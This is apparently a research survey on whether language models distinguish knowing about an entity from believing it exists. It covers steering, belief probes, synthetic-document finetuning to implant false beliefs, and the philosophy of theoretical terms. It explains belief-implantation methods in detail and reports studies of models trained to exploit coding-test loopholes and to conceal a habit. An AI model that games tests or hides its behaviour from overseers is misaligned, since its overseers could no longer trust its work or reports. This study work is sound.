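With the written instruction removed, Minder and colleagues found that setting c to 6 made the model follow the passage, and setting it to −6 made it answer from memory. The finetuned model gave the correct answer at both settings for 83% of the questions, compared with 95% when it had written instructions and no steering. The same direction worked for 73% of questions in the ordinary chat model, which had no training on the task and did much worse with written instructions. They also found similar directions in Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B.

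This is good evidence that a model can take in a claim without losing the information it already had. Given a prompt containing the claim that London is the capital of France, the model could still produce "Paris", and one number determined which answer it gave. The choice also seems to come before the answers, since the instruction took effect in layers 12 to 16 and the answers appeared only from about layer 24.

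However, the direction worked best when the model could copy its answer from the passage. It worked less well when the model had to infer the answer, for instance when the passage said that 5 + 1 = 8 and the question was what (5 + 1)/2 is. A historian reasoning as Priestley has to make many such inferences.

Choosing between the passage and memory also differs from choosing between the unreal and the real. A model's memory contains Holmes's address and the phlogiston theory of burning, while the passage in its prompt may be an accurate report of this morning's news. If Minder and colleagues had set c to −6 and asked where Holmes lives, the model would presumably have said Baker Street.

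### What somebody else thinks

Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024), in *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, tested whether language models represent what happens in a story separately from what a character believes happened. In one story, a barista called Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a coworker swaps it for almond milk. Noor sees the swap in only one of the story's two versions. Probes on many attention heads of Mistral 7B could decode what was really in the pitcher. Probes on a smaller group of heads, in the middle layers, could also decode what Noor believed, with over 80% accuracy.

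Zhu and colleagues then steered the most informative heads. In the table, "Both" is the share of stories where the model answered both versions correctly.

| Direction added | Mistral, character is right | Mistral, character is wrong | Mistral, both | DeepSeek, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 33% | 31% | 37% |
| Random | 97% | 33% | 32% | 40% |
| True for the character | 96% | 30% | 29% | 42% |
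| False in fact | 84% | 49% | 41% | 44% |
| True for the character and false in fact | 85% | 66% | 58% | 38% |

In the third row, a probe could read Noor's belief from these heads, but pushing them towards that belief did not improve Mistral's accuracy. Pushing them away from the facts helped somewhat, and a direction that combined the two helped most. In DeepSeek 7B, the combined push raised accuracy on false beliefs from 47% to 74% but lowered it on true ones, so the score for both hardly changed. The push may simply have made DeepSeek favour whichever answer differed from reality.

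Both models were weak at the task, while GPT-4 already got 97% of the pairs right. In later work on a wider range of models, *Brittle Minds, Fixable Activations* (2025), Bortoletto, Ruhdorfer and colleagues found that representations of other people's beliefs improve with size and finetuning, and used control tasks to rule out accidental cues. They could also correct wrong answers by editing activations. But the representations were sensitive to the wording of the prompt. According to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), the wording affected representations of characters' beliefs much more than the model's record of what had really happened.

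*Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) describes how a model answers questions about a character's beliefs. In a typical story, Bob fills a jar with beer, then Carla fills a cup with coffee. Llama 3 70B marks each character, container and drink as the first or second of its kind. It attaches the marks for Bob and the jar to the word "beer", and those for Carla and the cup to "coffee". When a question asks what Carla believes is in the cup, the model uses her mark and the cup's mark to look up which drink goes with them. This lookup returns the mark for the second drink, which the model then uses to retrieve the word "coffee".

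Prakash and colleagues tested that last step with a second story, in which Carla and her cup come first and the drinks are new, so that the right answer is "tea", the first drink mentioned. They copied the model's activation at the last token of this story into its run on the original one. Copying from the layers after 56 changed the answer from "coffee" to "tea" in all 80 cases, while copying from layers 34 to 52 changed it to "beer", which is the wrong answer to both stories. This would make sense if the activation at that stage encodes only "the first drink", because the first drink in the original story is beer. The researchers found the same mechanism in Llama 3.1 405B and Qwen2.5 14B.

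No character in these stories has a false belief, though. Bob either knows what is in the cup or has no idea, so a model would only need to keep track of who did what and who saw it.

### Tags or separate stores

*Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* reports experiments in which belief and fact do conflict. After "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red", a model has to answer blue for Anna's belief and red for the real cup. The researchers learned a small set of directions that controlled the model's answers about Anna's belief. The same directions also controlled its answers about the real cup, with 87 to 95% of their full effect.

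A different set of directions, at the last token of the question, controlled whose view the model gave. To test these, the researchers took the relevant part of an activation from a sentence about someone's belief concerning a different object and colour, such as that a bowl was green. When they copied it into a question that the model would have answered with "red", the model always answered "blue", the believer's answer to that question, and never "green". The copied part therefore acted something like an instruction to answer for the believer, and carried no information about what anyone believed. Deleting it during ordinary runs of OLMo-2 reduced correct answers about belief from 96% to zero. Deleting the counterpart for reality reduced correct answers about reality from 100% to 2%, and deleting random directions made almost no difference.

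A probe on the colour word also distinguished, with perfect accuracy, whether the word came from the sentence about Anna or the one about reality. The directions that controlled the colour did not depend on this distinction, so anyone relying on the probe would have looked for the separation in the wrong place.

These results fit a single store of claims tagged by who believes them, but they also fit a separate store for each person. Separate stores could use the same code, as Nichols and Stich suspected their boxes do, and the model would still need a way to choose between them. The experiments do show that a model can switch from one person's beliefs to another's without changing either set, but both designs require that ability.

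The lookback experiments support the single store more clearly. When a story says that Bob can see what Carla does, Llama seems to keep one record of the coffee and follow a link from Bob to Carla if a question requires it. A model with separate stores should instead copy that record into Bob's store. Prakash and colleagues warn that exactly what information the link carries can't be determined from stories with only two characters.

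The model may not need a second copy because the prompt already contains the word "coffee", which the model can attend to later. It can't do this for Priestley's beliefs, which it learned in training and has to retrieve from its weights. All these experiments used beliefs stated or implied in the prompt, so they don't show how a model stores the opinions of people it learned about in training.

Steele and colleagues also found that the switch between views extends beyond belief. Directions learned from sentences about how things might have been also controlled answers about paintings, beliefs and the past. Transfer between kinds of sentence averaged 0.71 to 0.89 in three models with about 3 billion weights each, on a scale where 0 is the effect of random directions and 1 is the effect on the kind of sentence used in training. This agrees with Leslie's conclusion that pretence and belief reports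 use the same form of representation.

But the switch can't be a marker for things that don't exist, because it also works for "yesterday", and yesterday's cup was as real as today's. The sentences change only the cup's colour, not whether it exists.

### The experiment that is missing

Nobody in these studies tried to change whether a model takes something to exist without changing what it knows about how people reason with the idea. The steering tests of truth and possibility described earlier don't fill this gap, because their effects were small or uneven and none concerned the existence of a named thing.

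Le Verrier's two planets would make a good test. He inferred Neptune from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus and Vulcan from irregularities in Mercury's. Astronomers found Neptune, but Vulcan doesn't exist. Both proposals have the same author, period and style of argument, so a direction that separates them is less likely to be detecting old-fashioned science. Neptune is a much more familiar name, however, so researchers would need to build the direction from many other pairs, matched for familiarity, and keep Le Verrier's planets for the final test.

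They would then push "Vulcan" towards "real" and ask several kinds of question. The answers should depend on what the push had changed:

| What the push changed | Says that Vulcan exists | Books telescope time to study it | Can explain Le Verrier's reasoning | Says that the aether exists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that Vulcan exists | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Only what the model says | Yes | No | Yes | No |
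| The character it is playing | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The question about the telescope is there because a model can report one thing and reason from another. Steele and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-3B a rule that blue and green things go to Anna, and red and brown things to Ben. One set of learned directions always changed the colour the model reported but never the recipient it named. Another set always changed the recipient, but changed the reported colour only 32% of the time. The separation was weaker in a second model, where the directions for the reported colour also changed the recipient in 49% of cases. Even so, steering that made a model say Vulcan exists might not affect its plans.

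The question about the aether would show whether steering had only made the model answer as a nineteenth-century astronomer would. Researchers should also compare the effect with that of steering along random directions and along the "known" direction from Ferrando and colleagues, in case the steering only makes the name seem more familiar.

A failure would be harder to interpret than a success. The model was presumably trained on many statements that Vulcan doesn't exist, and could infer this from other information it has about Mercury, so a push on the name alone might be too weak. There may also be no single direction that represents existence. A useful second experiment would be to push "Neptune" towards "unreal". If the model separates the concept from the belief, it should leave Neptune out when planning a space mission, but still be able to explain why Le Verrier expected to find it.

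## Training a model to treat an invented thing as real

Researchers have trained models to treat invented things as real by finetuning them on thousands of documents that take those things for granted. This directly tests whether a model's belief in one thing can change independently of its beliefs about others. If a model separates modelling a concept from believing that it refers, it should be able to start believing in an invented company without also starting to believe that Harry Potter is real.

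### How to implant a claim

The method is synthetic document finetuning. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, used it to teach Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, among other things, that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F. The usual temperature is 350°F.

Researchers begin with a several-paragraph description of a world in which the claim is true. It includes background, supporting reasons and consequences, because one false claim raises questions about other facts. For example, if gravity followed an inverse cube law, the length of the Earth's year might change too, and the description can specify whether it does.

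A language model then turns the description into about 40,000 documents. It lists kinds of document, such as news articles, academic papers and textbooks, proposes documents of each kind, writes them, and then criticises and revises them. The researchers put the same short tag at the start of every document and mix in 40,000 ordinary web pages. Without these precautions, the trained model tends to bring up the claim in unrelated conversations.

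Finally, they finetune the finished chatbot to predict this text, as in pretraining, except that it isn't penalized for failing to predict the tag. The synthetic documents are written like web pages and books, not like conversations with a chatbot. If the chatbot later recommends 450°F to a user, it is applying what it learned from the documents, much as Berglund's model answered in German after training on statements that Pangolin does.

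### How deep the belief goes

Slocum and colleagues use "belief depth" for the extent to which an implanted claim behaves like ordinary knowledge, and measure it in three ways. Generality is whether the model uses the claim in tasks only indirectly related to it. For example, a model taught the false baking temperature should use it when writing smart-oven software, and should allow for the extra heat when estimating a bakery's equipment maintenance costs. Robustness is whether the model maintains the claim when challenged, such as by a warning that it has just learned something false, a request to find the errors in a text containing the claim, or a four-turn debate with another model. The internal measure is whether truth probes classify the claim as they classify ordinary facts.

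The researchers tested 24 false claims of varying plausibility. Some were about events after the model's training data ended, such as Indonesia withdrawing its application to join the BRICS group of countries. Others were subtle technical errors, such as Roman concrete repairing itself by absorbing methane, and a few were blatant, such as the inverse cube law. For comparison, the researchers also tried stating the claim in an instruction and editing the weights directly. Claude wrote 20 instructions, and the researchers used the most effective one. They edited the weights with AlphaEdit, a method that replaces single facts, for example changing "350°F" to "450°F".

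Direct editing did badly throughout, often implanting one aspect of a claim without the rest. Instructions worked well in practical tasks and estimates, but the model often abandoned the claim when challenged. After training on synthetic documents, it held on to all but the least plausible claims and sometimes tried to persuade its opponent in the debate. Making a trained reasoning model think for longer, up to about 1,200 tokens, had little effect.

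The model trained on the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, but identified it as the error when asked to criticise a text that stated it. In Cohen's terms, this looks more like accepting a claim for an exercise than believing it.

An ordinary truth probe usually labelled the implanted claim true and the real fact false. But it did the same when the claim appeared only in an instruction, and the model often stopped asserting those claims under pressure. So when such a probe labels a claim true, that is weak evidence that the model believes it, as we would expect if the probe detects what counts as true in the current frame.

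Slocum and colleagues then looked for any direction that would expose the implanted falsehoods. They implanted 20 false and 20 true claims in a smaller Llama model, and added 20 topics about which they had implanted nothing. They trained a probe to separate true statements from false on 59 of these 60 topics, tested it on the remaining one, and repeated this for each topic. Because some of the implanted claims were true, the probe couldn't succeed just by recognising synthetic material. It identified most of the falsehoods, but missed all the false claims about events after the model's training data ended and three of the five about earlier events.

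Detecting an implanted claim with a probe doesn't prove that the model disbelieves it. The researchers found that one of these probes relied partly on patterns that are active in hypothetical scenarios, so the model may store some implanted claims as it stores suppositions. But the probe also relied on patterns that mark text as normal, and the synthetic documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do.

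Even a claim that passes the behavioural tests may not influence later learning as a belief should. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) implanted in a model the view that exploiting loopholes in coding tests is acceptable because it helps developers find and fix those loopholes. The model endorsed this view when questioned, applied it in related contexts and defended it in debate. They then trained the model with rewards that taught it to exploit such loopholes. Instructing models during the same kind of training that this was acceptable stopped them from becoming misaligned in other ways, but implanting the view did not, and the model ended up more misaligned than one trained without the implanted view.

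### Asking whether something is real

Cakes, concrete and gravity all exist, so a model can acquire false beliefs about them without changing its beliefs about what exists. In *Pre-training Interventions, Ex Post Facto*, Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026) tested belief in existence directly. They trained models on sets of about 40,000 documents featuring an invented AI company, Nexus Research, and its language model, PRISM-4. One document is a letter from the company's billing department to a Stanford academic who has disputed a $12,750 charge for grant proposals. Each set also gave PRISM-4 a habit that the researchers wanted the trained model to pick up, such as putting animal welfare ahead of its user's wishes.

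The researchers then tested the models on Nexus Research, PRISM-4 and 146 other entities. Of those 146, 50 were real, such as Marie Curie and penicillin. Another 49 came from known fiction, such as Harry Potter and the Tyrell Corporation, the android manufacturer in *Blade Runner*. The remaining 47 were made up, such as Orrenhaus Labs and the Crexylin Tablet, and the researchers searched the web to check that nothing matched their names.

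In the "real or fictional" completion test, the model receives a question and the start of an answer, such as "Is Harry Potter real or fictional? It is". The researchers calculate how likely it is to continue with "real." and how likely with "fictional.". An answer with more tokens tends to be less probable, so they first adjust for length by taking the nth root of the probability of an answer with n tokens:

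q(answer) = P(answer)^(1/n)

score = q(real) / (q(real) + q(fictional))

Suppose each answer has two tokens, a word and a full stop, and the model gives "real." a probability of 0.04 and "fictional." a probability of 0.36. The square roots are 0.2 and 0.6, so the score is 0.2/(0.2 + 0.6), or 0.25. Without the square roots, it would be 0.10. Taking the roots pulls scores towards 0.5, so a score of 0.25 doesn't mean the model would say "real" a quarter of the time.

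Nutter and colleagues average each entity's score over several instructions and seven wordings, including "real or imaginary" and "real or invented". They chose the seven wordings from 15 candidates because the original models' scores for real and unreal entities differed clearly on them. On some rejected wordings, such as "In truth, Harry Potter is", the scores hardly differed.

Reality separation is the average score for real entities minus the average for fictional or made-up ones. Reality drift is how much of that separation a model loses through training. Before training, Alibaba's Qwen3-14B gave real entities an average of 0.929 and made-up ones 0.055, a separation of 0.874. After training on the documents, the averages were 0.903 and 0.589. The separation fell to 0.314, a drift of 0.56.

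The training raised the average score for Nexus Research and PRISM-4 from 25% to 95%, as intended, but it also raised the scores of entities unrelated to the documents. The Tyrell Corporation's score rose from 3% to 53%, and Harry Potter's from 1% to 55%. In Llama 3.3 70B, the separation between real and made-up entities fell from 78 to 23 percentage points, and the separation between real entities and known fiction fell from 87 to 50.

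A historian who found 40,000 letters and reports about an unfamiliar company would reasonably conclude that it existed, but the documents would give her no reason to reconsider whether Harry Potter existed.

### Adding the documents at a different stage

Nutter and colleagues suspected that the documents interfere with the finetuning that turned the pretrained network into an assistant. Developers could avoid this by adding the documents before that stage, but they would then have to repeat the whole stage for every new set. Grafting is a cheaper approximation. The researchers train the pretrained network on the documents, record how much each weight changes, and add the same changes to the finished assistant:

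grafted weight = assistant weight + (pretrained weight after the documents − pretrained weight before them)

Suppose a weight is 0.50 in the pretrained network and 0.53 in the assistant. If training on the documents lowers the pretrained weight to 0.48, the change is −0.02. Adding that change to the assistant's weight gives a grafted weight of 0.51.

The tag that Slocum and colleagues put on every document also affects the result. Nutter and colleagues left it out of their main experiments and trained only on the synthetic documents, without web pages, so their main results come from a harsher setup than the one described above. The table gives average scores on Qwen3-14B, as percentages, with and without the tag.

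| | Nexus Research and PRISM-4 | Real | Known fiction | Made up | Real minus made up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 25 | 93 | 8 | 6 | 87 |
| Documents added to the assistant | 95 | 90 | 52 | 59 | 31 |
| The same, with tags | 92 | 87 | 26 | 28 | 60 |
| Grafting | 98 | 93 | 30 | 23 | 70 |
| Grafting, with tags | 94 | 92 | 16 | 10 | 82 |

Grafting implanted belief in the company at least as strongly and avoided about two thirds of the drift on made-up entities. It avoided nearly four fifths of the drift in Llama, but only 37% in DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a much larger model with 284 billion parameters.

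Grafted models picked up PRISM-4's habits less strongly, especially in Llama, but an experiment with five other false claims suggests that this weaker effect isn't the only reason grafting causes less drift. The researchers stopped ordinary training when it had implanted the claims about as firmly as grafting had (84% against 82%). Separation was then 60 points with ordinary training and 81 with grafting, compared with 87 originally.

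The tag roughly halved the scores of unrelated unreal entities when the researchers trained the assistant directly. The model may have learned to associate some of the documents' oddness with the tag, which ordinary questions don't contain. This resembles labelling a claim "in the Holmes stories", although PRISM-4's score stayed high despite the tag. The tag also weakened the habits. When the researchers compensated by multiplying the weight changes by 1.5, the drift came back. Separation fell to between 9 and 35 points in the four directly trained models, and to between 41 and 71 in the grafted ones.

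For one habit, Nutter and colleagues also continued training the pretrained Qwen network on the documents, mixed with ordinary text, and then turned it into an assistant with 200,000 further examples. The resulting model gave Nexus Research and PRISM-4 a score of about 95%, but scored other made-up entities only five points higher than a comparison model that had never seen the documents did. That comparison model already scored the company and its product at 53%, so it accepted invented entities more readily than the commercial version of Qwen. Even so, this is the study's best evidence that a model can come to believe in one invented thing while its view of others barely changes.

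Timing also mattered in OLMo 3 32B, whose developers publish versions from each stage of training. Weight changes learned before the model became an assistant reduced the final version's separation by less than 3 points. Changes learned at any later stage reduced it by between 23 and 30 points.

### Real things that lost credit

Nutter and colleagues also applied truth probes to statements such as "Marie Curie exists in the real world" and "Marie Curie is fictional". They had trained the probes on unrelated facts before training the models on any of the documents. The probe readings for real and made-up entities also moved closer together, but mainly because those for real entities fell. In Qwen, the average reading fell from 76% to 60% for real entities and rose from 45% to 50% for made-up ones. In the completion test, by contrast, nearly all the change came from higher scores for made-up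 entities. Grafting reduced the loss in the probe readings too, leaving real entities at 67%.

The probes still worked. In plain text, they continued to rank unrelated true statements above false ones almost perfectly in the trained Qwen models.

The probe's reading for known fiction stayed at about 51% throughout, which does not necessarily contradict Harry Potter's rise in the completion test. Two of the four statements were about whether the entity exists anywhere in reality, fiction or legend, and Harry Potter does exist in fiction, so a perfect probe would give him an average of 50%. The readings for Nexus Research and PRISM-4 are harder to explain. They rose only from 47% to 54%, far less than we would expect from the completion test.

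Training reduced the chance that the probe ranked a real entity above an unreal one from 84% to 65% in Qwen, but only from 84% to 82% in Llama. Llama's average readings for real and made-up entities did move much closer together. But the trained model still had nearly as much information about which entities were real, even though its answers in the completion test had changed drastically.

### A model that accepts any claim in a tag

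Synthetic document finetuning normally needs a new model for each set of claims. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger instead trained one model, Qwen3-8B, to accept any claim inside a special tag in its prompt. They used nearly half a million documents about roughly a thousand claims. Each document followed a prompt with the relevant claim in the tag, and the model learned to predict only the document. They included some true claims so that the model would not learn to treat the tag as a sign of falsehood. They also added ordinary questions with no tag, an empty tag or an irrelevant claim in the tag, so that the model would otherwise behave as before.

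They then tested claims that had not appeared in training. When the tag contained the claim that Bill Gates founded Apple in Seattle in 1995, the model calculated that the company was 28 years old, using 2023 as the current year. In its written reasoning, it presented the founding date as something it remembered.

Sutradhar and Roger counted an answer as showing belief only if the model used the claim without citing the prompt as its source. On simple questions, the share of such answers rose from 9% in the original model to 65% after training on 100 claims and 86% after training on 10,000. The trained model was easier to argue out of a claim than models trained on that claim alone. A larger Qwen model, with 27 billion parameters, used the claims about 90% of the time, but used them without citing the prompt at most 20% of the time. It apparently followed the tag while keeping track of where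 the claims came from.

The researchers also rewarded the smaller model for using a claim without mentioning the tag. This raised the rate of apparent belief, but they warn that the reward may only have taught the model not to mention the claim's source.

The researchers used a Jacobian lens to look for doubts that the model did not express. The lens translates an activation from the middle of the model into the words it makes more likely later on. For each layer, they estimated a matrix J that approximates how changes to an activation h at that layer affect the activation at the last layer. The model's output stage then converts J × h into a score for every token. They counted how many of the ten highest-scoring tokens were words such as "false", "wrong" and "mistaken", in English or Chinese.

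In the original model, the average count was 0.53 just after a false claim in the tag and 0.01 just after a true one. In the model trained to accept tagged claims, it was 0.01 for both. In models trained on a single false claim, it was 0.01 for that claim but 0.32 for false claims they had not been trained on, so the training had removed the sign of doubt selectively.

The lens is less informative about the model trained on tags. When the researchers put untagged false statements in its prompt, the count was about 0.3, compared with 1.74 in the original model. Training therefore reduced signs of falsity even for untagged claims. The model may have learned to stop checking whether its prompt is true, which is different from believing it. A historian reasoning as Priestley doesn't keep thinking "false" either. Before the reward training, the count also didn't predict which claims the model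 would defend when a user challenged them.

Sutradhar and Roger measured reality separation with a similar completion test. They paired 24 made-up entities with real ones of the same kind, such as the invented mineral orrenite with olivine. Separation was 0.94 in the original model, averaged 0.62 across 25 models trained on one false claim each, and was 0.84 in the model trained on tags. Real entities averaged a score of about 95% in every case. Separation fell because the average score for made-up entities rose from 1% to 34% with training on single claims and to 12% with the tag method.

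Scores for known fiction hardly changed in Sutradhar and Roger's study. After training on single claims, entities such as Hogwarts and Darth Vader averaged 6%, compared with 52% for known fiction in the experiment by Nutter and colleagues. Part of the difference comes from the scoring formula, since Sutradhar and Roger did not adjust for length. If the full stop after each answer is nearly certain, their 6% corresponds to about 20% under the other formula. The training may explain much of the rest. Sutradhar and Roger trained each model on 10,000 documents about one claim, and many of the claims were about real things such as Apple and Netflix. Nutter and colleagues trained their models on four times as many documents, all set in a world with an invented company.

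### Whether only the answers changed

The completion test offers a choice between two answers, so training may have changed how the models answer this kind of question without changing what they take to exist. The averages don't fit the simplest version of this explanation, which is that the models became more inclined to say "real" about anything. For made-up entities in Qwen3-14B, the score rose from 5.5% to 58.9%, an increase of about 25-fold in the odds of "real". The same increase would have taken real entities from 92.9% to over 99%, but their score fell to 90.3%. This calculation is rough because it treats all the entities in each group as having the same score, but the discrepancy is large.

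More troublingly, the models seldom gave either answer much probability. In four of the seven wordings, the two answers together typically had less than 5% of the probability in the original Qwen model, so the score compares two unlikely continuations. Nutter and colleagues therefore let the models finish the sentence freely, eight times for each prompt, and had another model judge whether each reply said that the entity exists. The table gives the percentage that did, excluding unclear replies.

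| | Known fiction, before | Known fiction, after | Made up, before | Made up, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 1 | 30 | 1 | 58 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2 | 18 | 11 | 65 |

In free replies, the drift is just as strong for made-up entities but weaker for known fiction, so the trained Qwen would probably say that Harry Potter is real less often than the 55% figure suggests.

But free replies are still answers, and a model could answer badly while retaining accurate information. The probe results suggest this happened in Llama, where real entities still ranked above unreal ones almost as well as before. In Qwen the ranking got worse along with the answers, which this objection does not explain.

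Later training gives some further evidence that the information survived. Nutter and colleagues finetuned the trained models on about 4,000 chat transcripts, most of which showed the assistant concealing its habit. Afterwards, Qwen affirmed the existence of made-up entities in only 4% of its free replies, and of known-fiction entities in 5%. Transcripts about concealing a habit are unlikely to have retaught the model that the Tyrell Corporation is fictional. They more likely restored its use of information it already had. The finetuning also reduced its belief in Nexus Research and PRISM-4, whose existence it now affirmed only about half the time.

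I think the objection is partly right. Much of the drift seems to come from the model failing to use a distinction it still has, especially in Llama. But that distinction matters in its own right. Before training, Qwen gave Harry Potter 1%, although it must have read far more about him than about the Antikythera mechanism, an ancient Greek device on the list of real entities. Finished models evidently distinguish knowing about something from taking it to exist, and the distinction doesn't simply follow fame. Narrow training can blur it, at least in how a model answers, without teaching the model anything new about the entities affected.

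These studies did not check whether a model that had begun to call Harry Potter real could still describe his world as well as before. The general tests suggest that it could, since Qwen's average across tests of knowledge, reasoning and practical tasks fell only from 81% to 75%. The studies also did not test whether the models would act on their answers. A researcher could test this by asking a model which robotics companies a factory should approach for a quotation and checking whether it lists the Tyrell Corporation.

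## Whether understanding a word requires sharing its users' commitments

The experiments so far assume that a speaker can understand a word without sharing the beliefs of the people who use it. The historian of chemistry, who understands "phlogiston" but doesn't believe in it, seems to show that this is possible. But some philosophers think that having a concept means being willing to draw certain inferences with it. Others think that we can't interpret people at all unless we agree with them about most things. If either group is right, people and machines can model a concept without sharing its users' commitments only up to a point.

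### Splitting phlogiston theory in two

In 1929 Frank Ramsey showed how to state a scientific theory without using its new words. Rudolf Carnap later used this method to separate what a theory claims about the world from what it contributes to the meaning of those words. David Lewis revised Carnap's proposal in *How to Define Theoretical Terms* (1970).

Suppose that phlogiston theory adds only one new word to the language, "phlogiston", or p for short. The rest of the theory uses words that chemists already understood, such as "burn", "air" and "metal". Join all its claims into one long sentence, T(p): everything that burns contains p, burning drives p into the air, air can hold only so much p, and so on. Then put a variable in place of p:

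- Ramsey sentence: ∃x T(x)
- Carnap sentence: ∃x T(x) → T(p)

The Ramsey sentence means that something does everything the theory attributes to phlogiston. The Carnap sentence means that if anything does, phlogiston does. Together they are equivalent to the original theory, T(p). If T(p) is true, something satisfies T, so both sentences are true. If both sentences are true, T(p) follows by modus ponens.

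Anything T(p) implies in the old words about candles and mice in jars also follows from the Ramsey sentence alone. The Carnap sentence implies nothing in the old words except truths of logic. Carnap therefore took the Ramsey sentence to be the factual part of a theory and the Carnap sentence to be true by virtue of meaning.

Priestley accepted both the Carnap sentence and the Ramsey sentence. The historian accepts the Carnap sentence but rejects the Ramsey sentence, so she understands the word "phlogiston" without believing that it refers. Someone could also accept the Ramsey sentence without understanding the word. For example, a Londoner in 1760 might have agreed that some substance escapes from everything that burns, but thought that "phlogiston" was a brand of lamp oil.

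Lewis noticed a gap in this. A conditional is true whenever its "if" part is false, so if nothing satisfies T, the Carnap sentence is true whatever "phlogiston" refers to. The historian could accept it, reject the Ramsey sentence, and still suppose that phlogiston was something or other. Lewis thought she should simply say that there is no such thing, and added a rule to that effect:

¬∃x T(x) → ¬∃x (x = p)

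On Lewis's account, "phlogiston" refers to the one thing that satisfies T, if there is exactly one. If nothing satisfies T, or several things do, the word refers to nothing. It still has a sense, because the same rule determines what it would refer to in any other possible world. Lewis compares such terms to "Santa Claus", which refers to nothing but isn't meaningless.

This is Russell's treatment of names on a larger scale, so Kripke's objection applies to it. Something might satisfy T by coincidence without being what the theory's users were talking about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theoretical Terms in Science* (2013) describes a related problem for Carnap, that on the standard interpretation the Ramsey sentence can be true while the original theory is false. But Kripke's objection is weaker for scientific terms than for Holmes. Le Verrier introduced "Vulcan" for whatever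 planet was disturbing Mercury's orbit, and if astronomers had found such a planet, it would have been Vulcan.

Deciding which claims belong in T is harder. Papineau (1996) points out in *Theory-Dependent Terms* that nothing seems to settle which of a theory's assumptions help to define its terms. If all of them do, any error makes the term empty, and early physicists who were wrong about some properties of electrons were not referring to anything. Lewis therefore allowed a term to refer to something that comes close enough to satisfying the theory. But if T is weak enough, even phlogiston counts as existing. In 1871 the English chemist William Odling argued that the phlogiston theorists had been describing what chemists of his own day called potential energy. The historian can agree with Odling about the chemistry and still deny that phlogiston exists, because she thinks only a substance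 can make a theory of a substance true, and potential energy is not one.

### Experts who refuse the inference

The historian does accept the Carnap sentence, so perhaps understanding "phlogiston" requires at least that commitment. In their paired papers, *Blind Reasoning* (2003), Boghossian and Williamson disagree about whether having a concept requires accepting certain inferences. Williamson argues that someone who rejects a supposedly required inference can still have the concept, simply by understanding a word for it.

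His best-known example, from a 2007 book, is Peter, a native speaker of English who rejects "Every vixen is a vixen", even though it looks like a sentence that anyone who understands it must accept. Peter has a theory of logic on which "Every F is a G" implies that there is at least one F. He has also read on the internet that foxes don't exist and that the British secret service fakes the evidence for them. Since he thinks there are no vixens, he thinks the sentence is false. Peter is wrong about logic and about foxes, but he knows that a vixen is supposed to be a female fox, and his friends can argue with him in ordinary English.

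In 1985 the logician Vann McGee argued that modus ponens sometimes fails. In his example, polls before the 1980 American election showed the Republican Ronald Reagan well ahead of the Democrat Jimmy Carter, with another Republican, John Anderson, a distant third. People had good reason to believe that a Republican would win, and that if a Republican won, then if Reagan didn't win, Anderson would. But they didn't have good reason to conclude that if Reagan didn't win, Anderson would, because Carter was much more likely to. Most logicians think McGee is wrong, but he clearly understands the word "if".

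Quine said something similar about people who deny basic laws of logic, accusing them of changing the subject. In *Analyticity and the Deviant Logician*, Flanagan (2012) defends part of Quine's view, arguing that a charitable interpreter can attribute a trivial error about meaning to Williamson's philosophers. This diagnosis seems unnecessary for Peter, because he uses "every" as other people do in almost every sentence, and his theory explains the exception.

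*Is Understanding Epistemic in Nature?* argues that Williamson's examples defeat only the most demanding version of the view he attacks. A milder version might require a person to accept most of the usual inferences, but no particular one. Williamson could accept that, since he thinks Peter still understands despite being unorthodox on one point because he is orthodox on so many others.

### A word with an accusation built in

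Paul Boghossian, in his half of the exchange, asks what entitles us to reason by modus ponens when any attempt to justify the rule seems to use it. He answers that nobody could have the concept *if* without being willing to reason this way, so we are not to blame for doing it without a justification.

If this worked for every concept, people could justify a prejudice by building it into a word. The British philosopher Michael Dummett's example was "Boche", a term of abuse for Germans from the time of the First World War. Boghossian states its rules like this:

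- x is German, so x is Boche.
- x is Boche, so x is cruel.

Anyone who follows both rules will conclude that all Germans are cruel, and having a word for it entitles nobody to that conclusion.

Boghossian uses Ramsey and Carnap sentences to explain what is wrong with such concepts. He imagines a theorist who thinks that water is made of another substance, "aqua", which is in turn made of H₂O. If the rules for "aqua" take us from "x is water" to "x is aqua", and from there to "x is H₂O", then nobody who believes in water can have the concept without also believing in aqua. Boghossian calls this concept defective because it leaves no room for asking whether aqua exists. Ordinary scientific concepts leave room for such doubts, so a physicist who doubts that neutrinos exist can have the concept *neutrino* by accepting only its Carnap sentence. Boghossian objects to designing a concept so that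 "only those who believe a certain creed are allowed to possess it".

So a leading defender of compulsory inferences agrees with the historian about phlogiston. He makes an exception for basic logic. Accepting a Carnap sentence already requires the concepts *if* and *something*, so nobody can use one to understand those two concepts without committing to their inferences.

His account of "Boche" is less convincing. He finds it plausible that people have the concept only if they are willing to follow both rules. A historian who reads a British soldier's letters from 1916 isn't willing to follow them, yet she knows exactly what the soldier meant. *Conservatives and racists* (2008) makes the general point that many speakers avoid such words and think it wrong to use them, but that this doesn't mean they fail to understand them.

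François Recanati denies that understanding a word is enough for having the concept that goes with it, so the reader of the letters might understand "Boche" and lack the concept. She could still predict and explain what the soldier wrote, which is all that modelling a concept requires. Williamson (2003), in *Inference, Reference and the Semantics of Pejoratives*, proposes instead to separate a word's contribution to truth from its other associations. In his later work, "Boche" refers to the same people as "German", and the suggestion of cruelty does not affect whether a sentence is true. Christopher Hom and Robert May hold that terms of abuse refer to nobody, because nobody deserves contempt for belonging to a group. On their view, "Boche" is as empty as "phlogiston", and a bigot's mistake is similar to Priestley's in believing that phlogiston existed.

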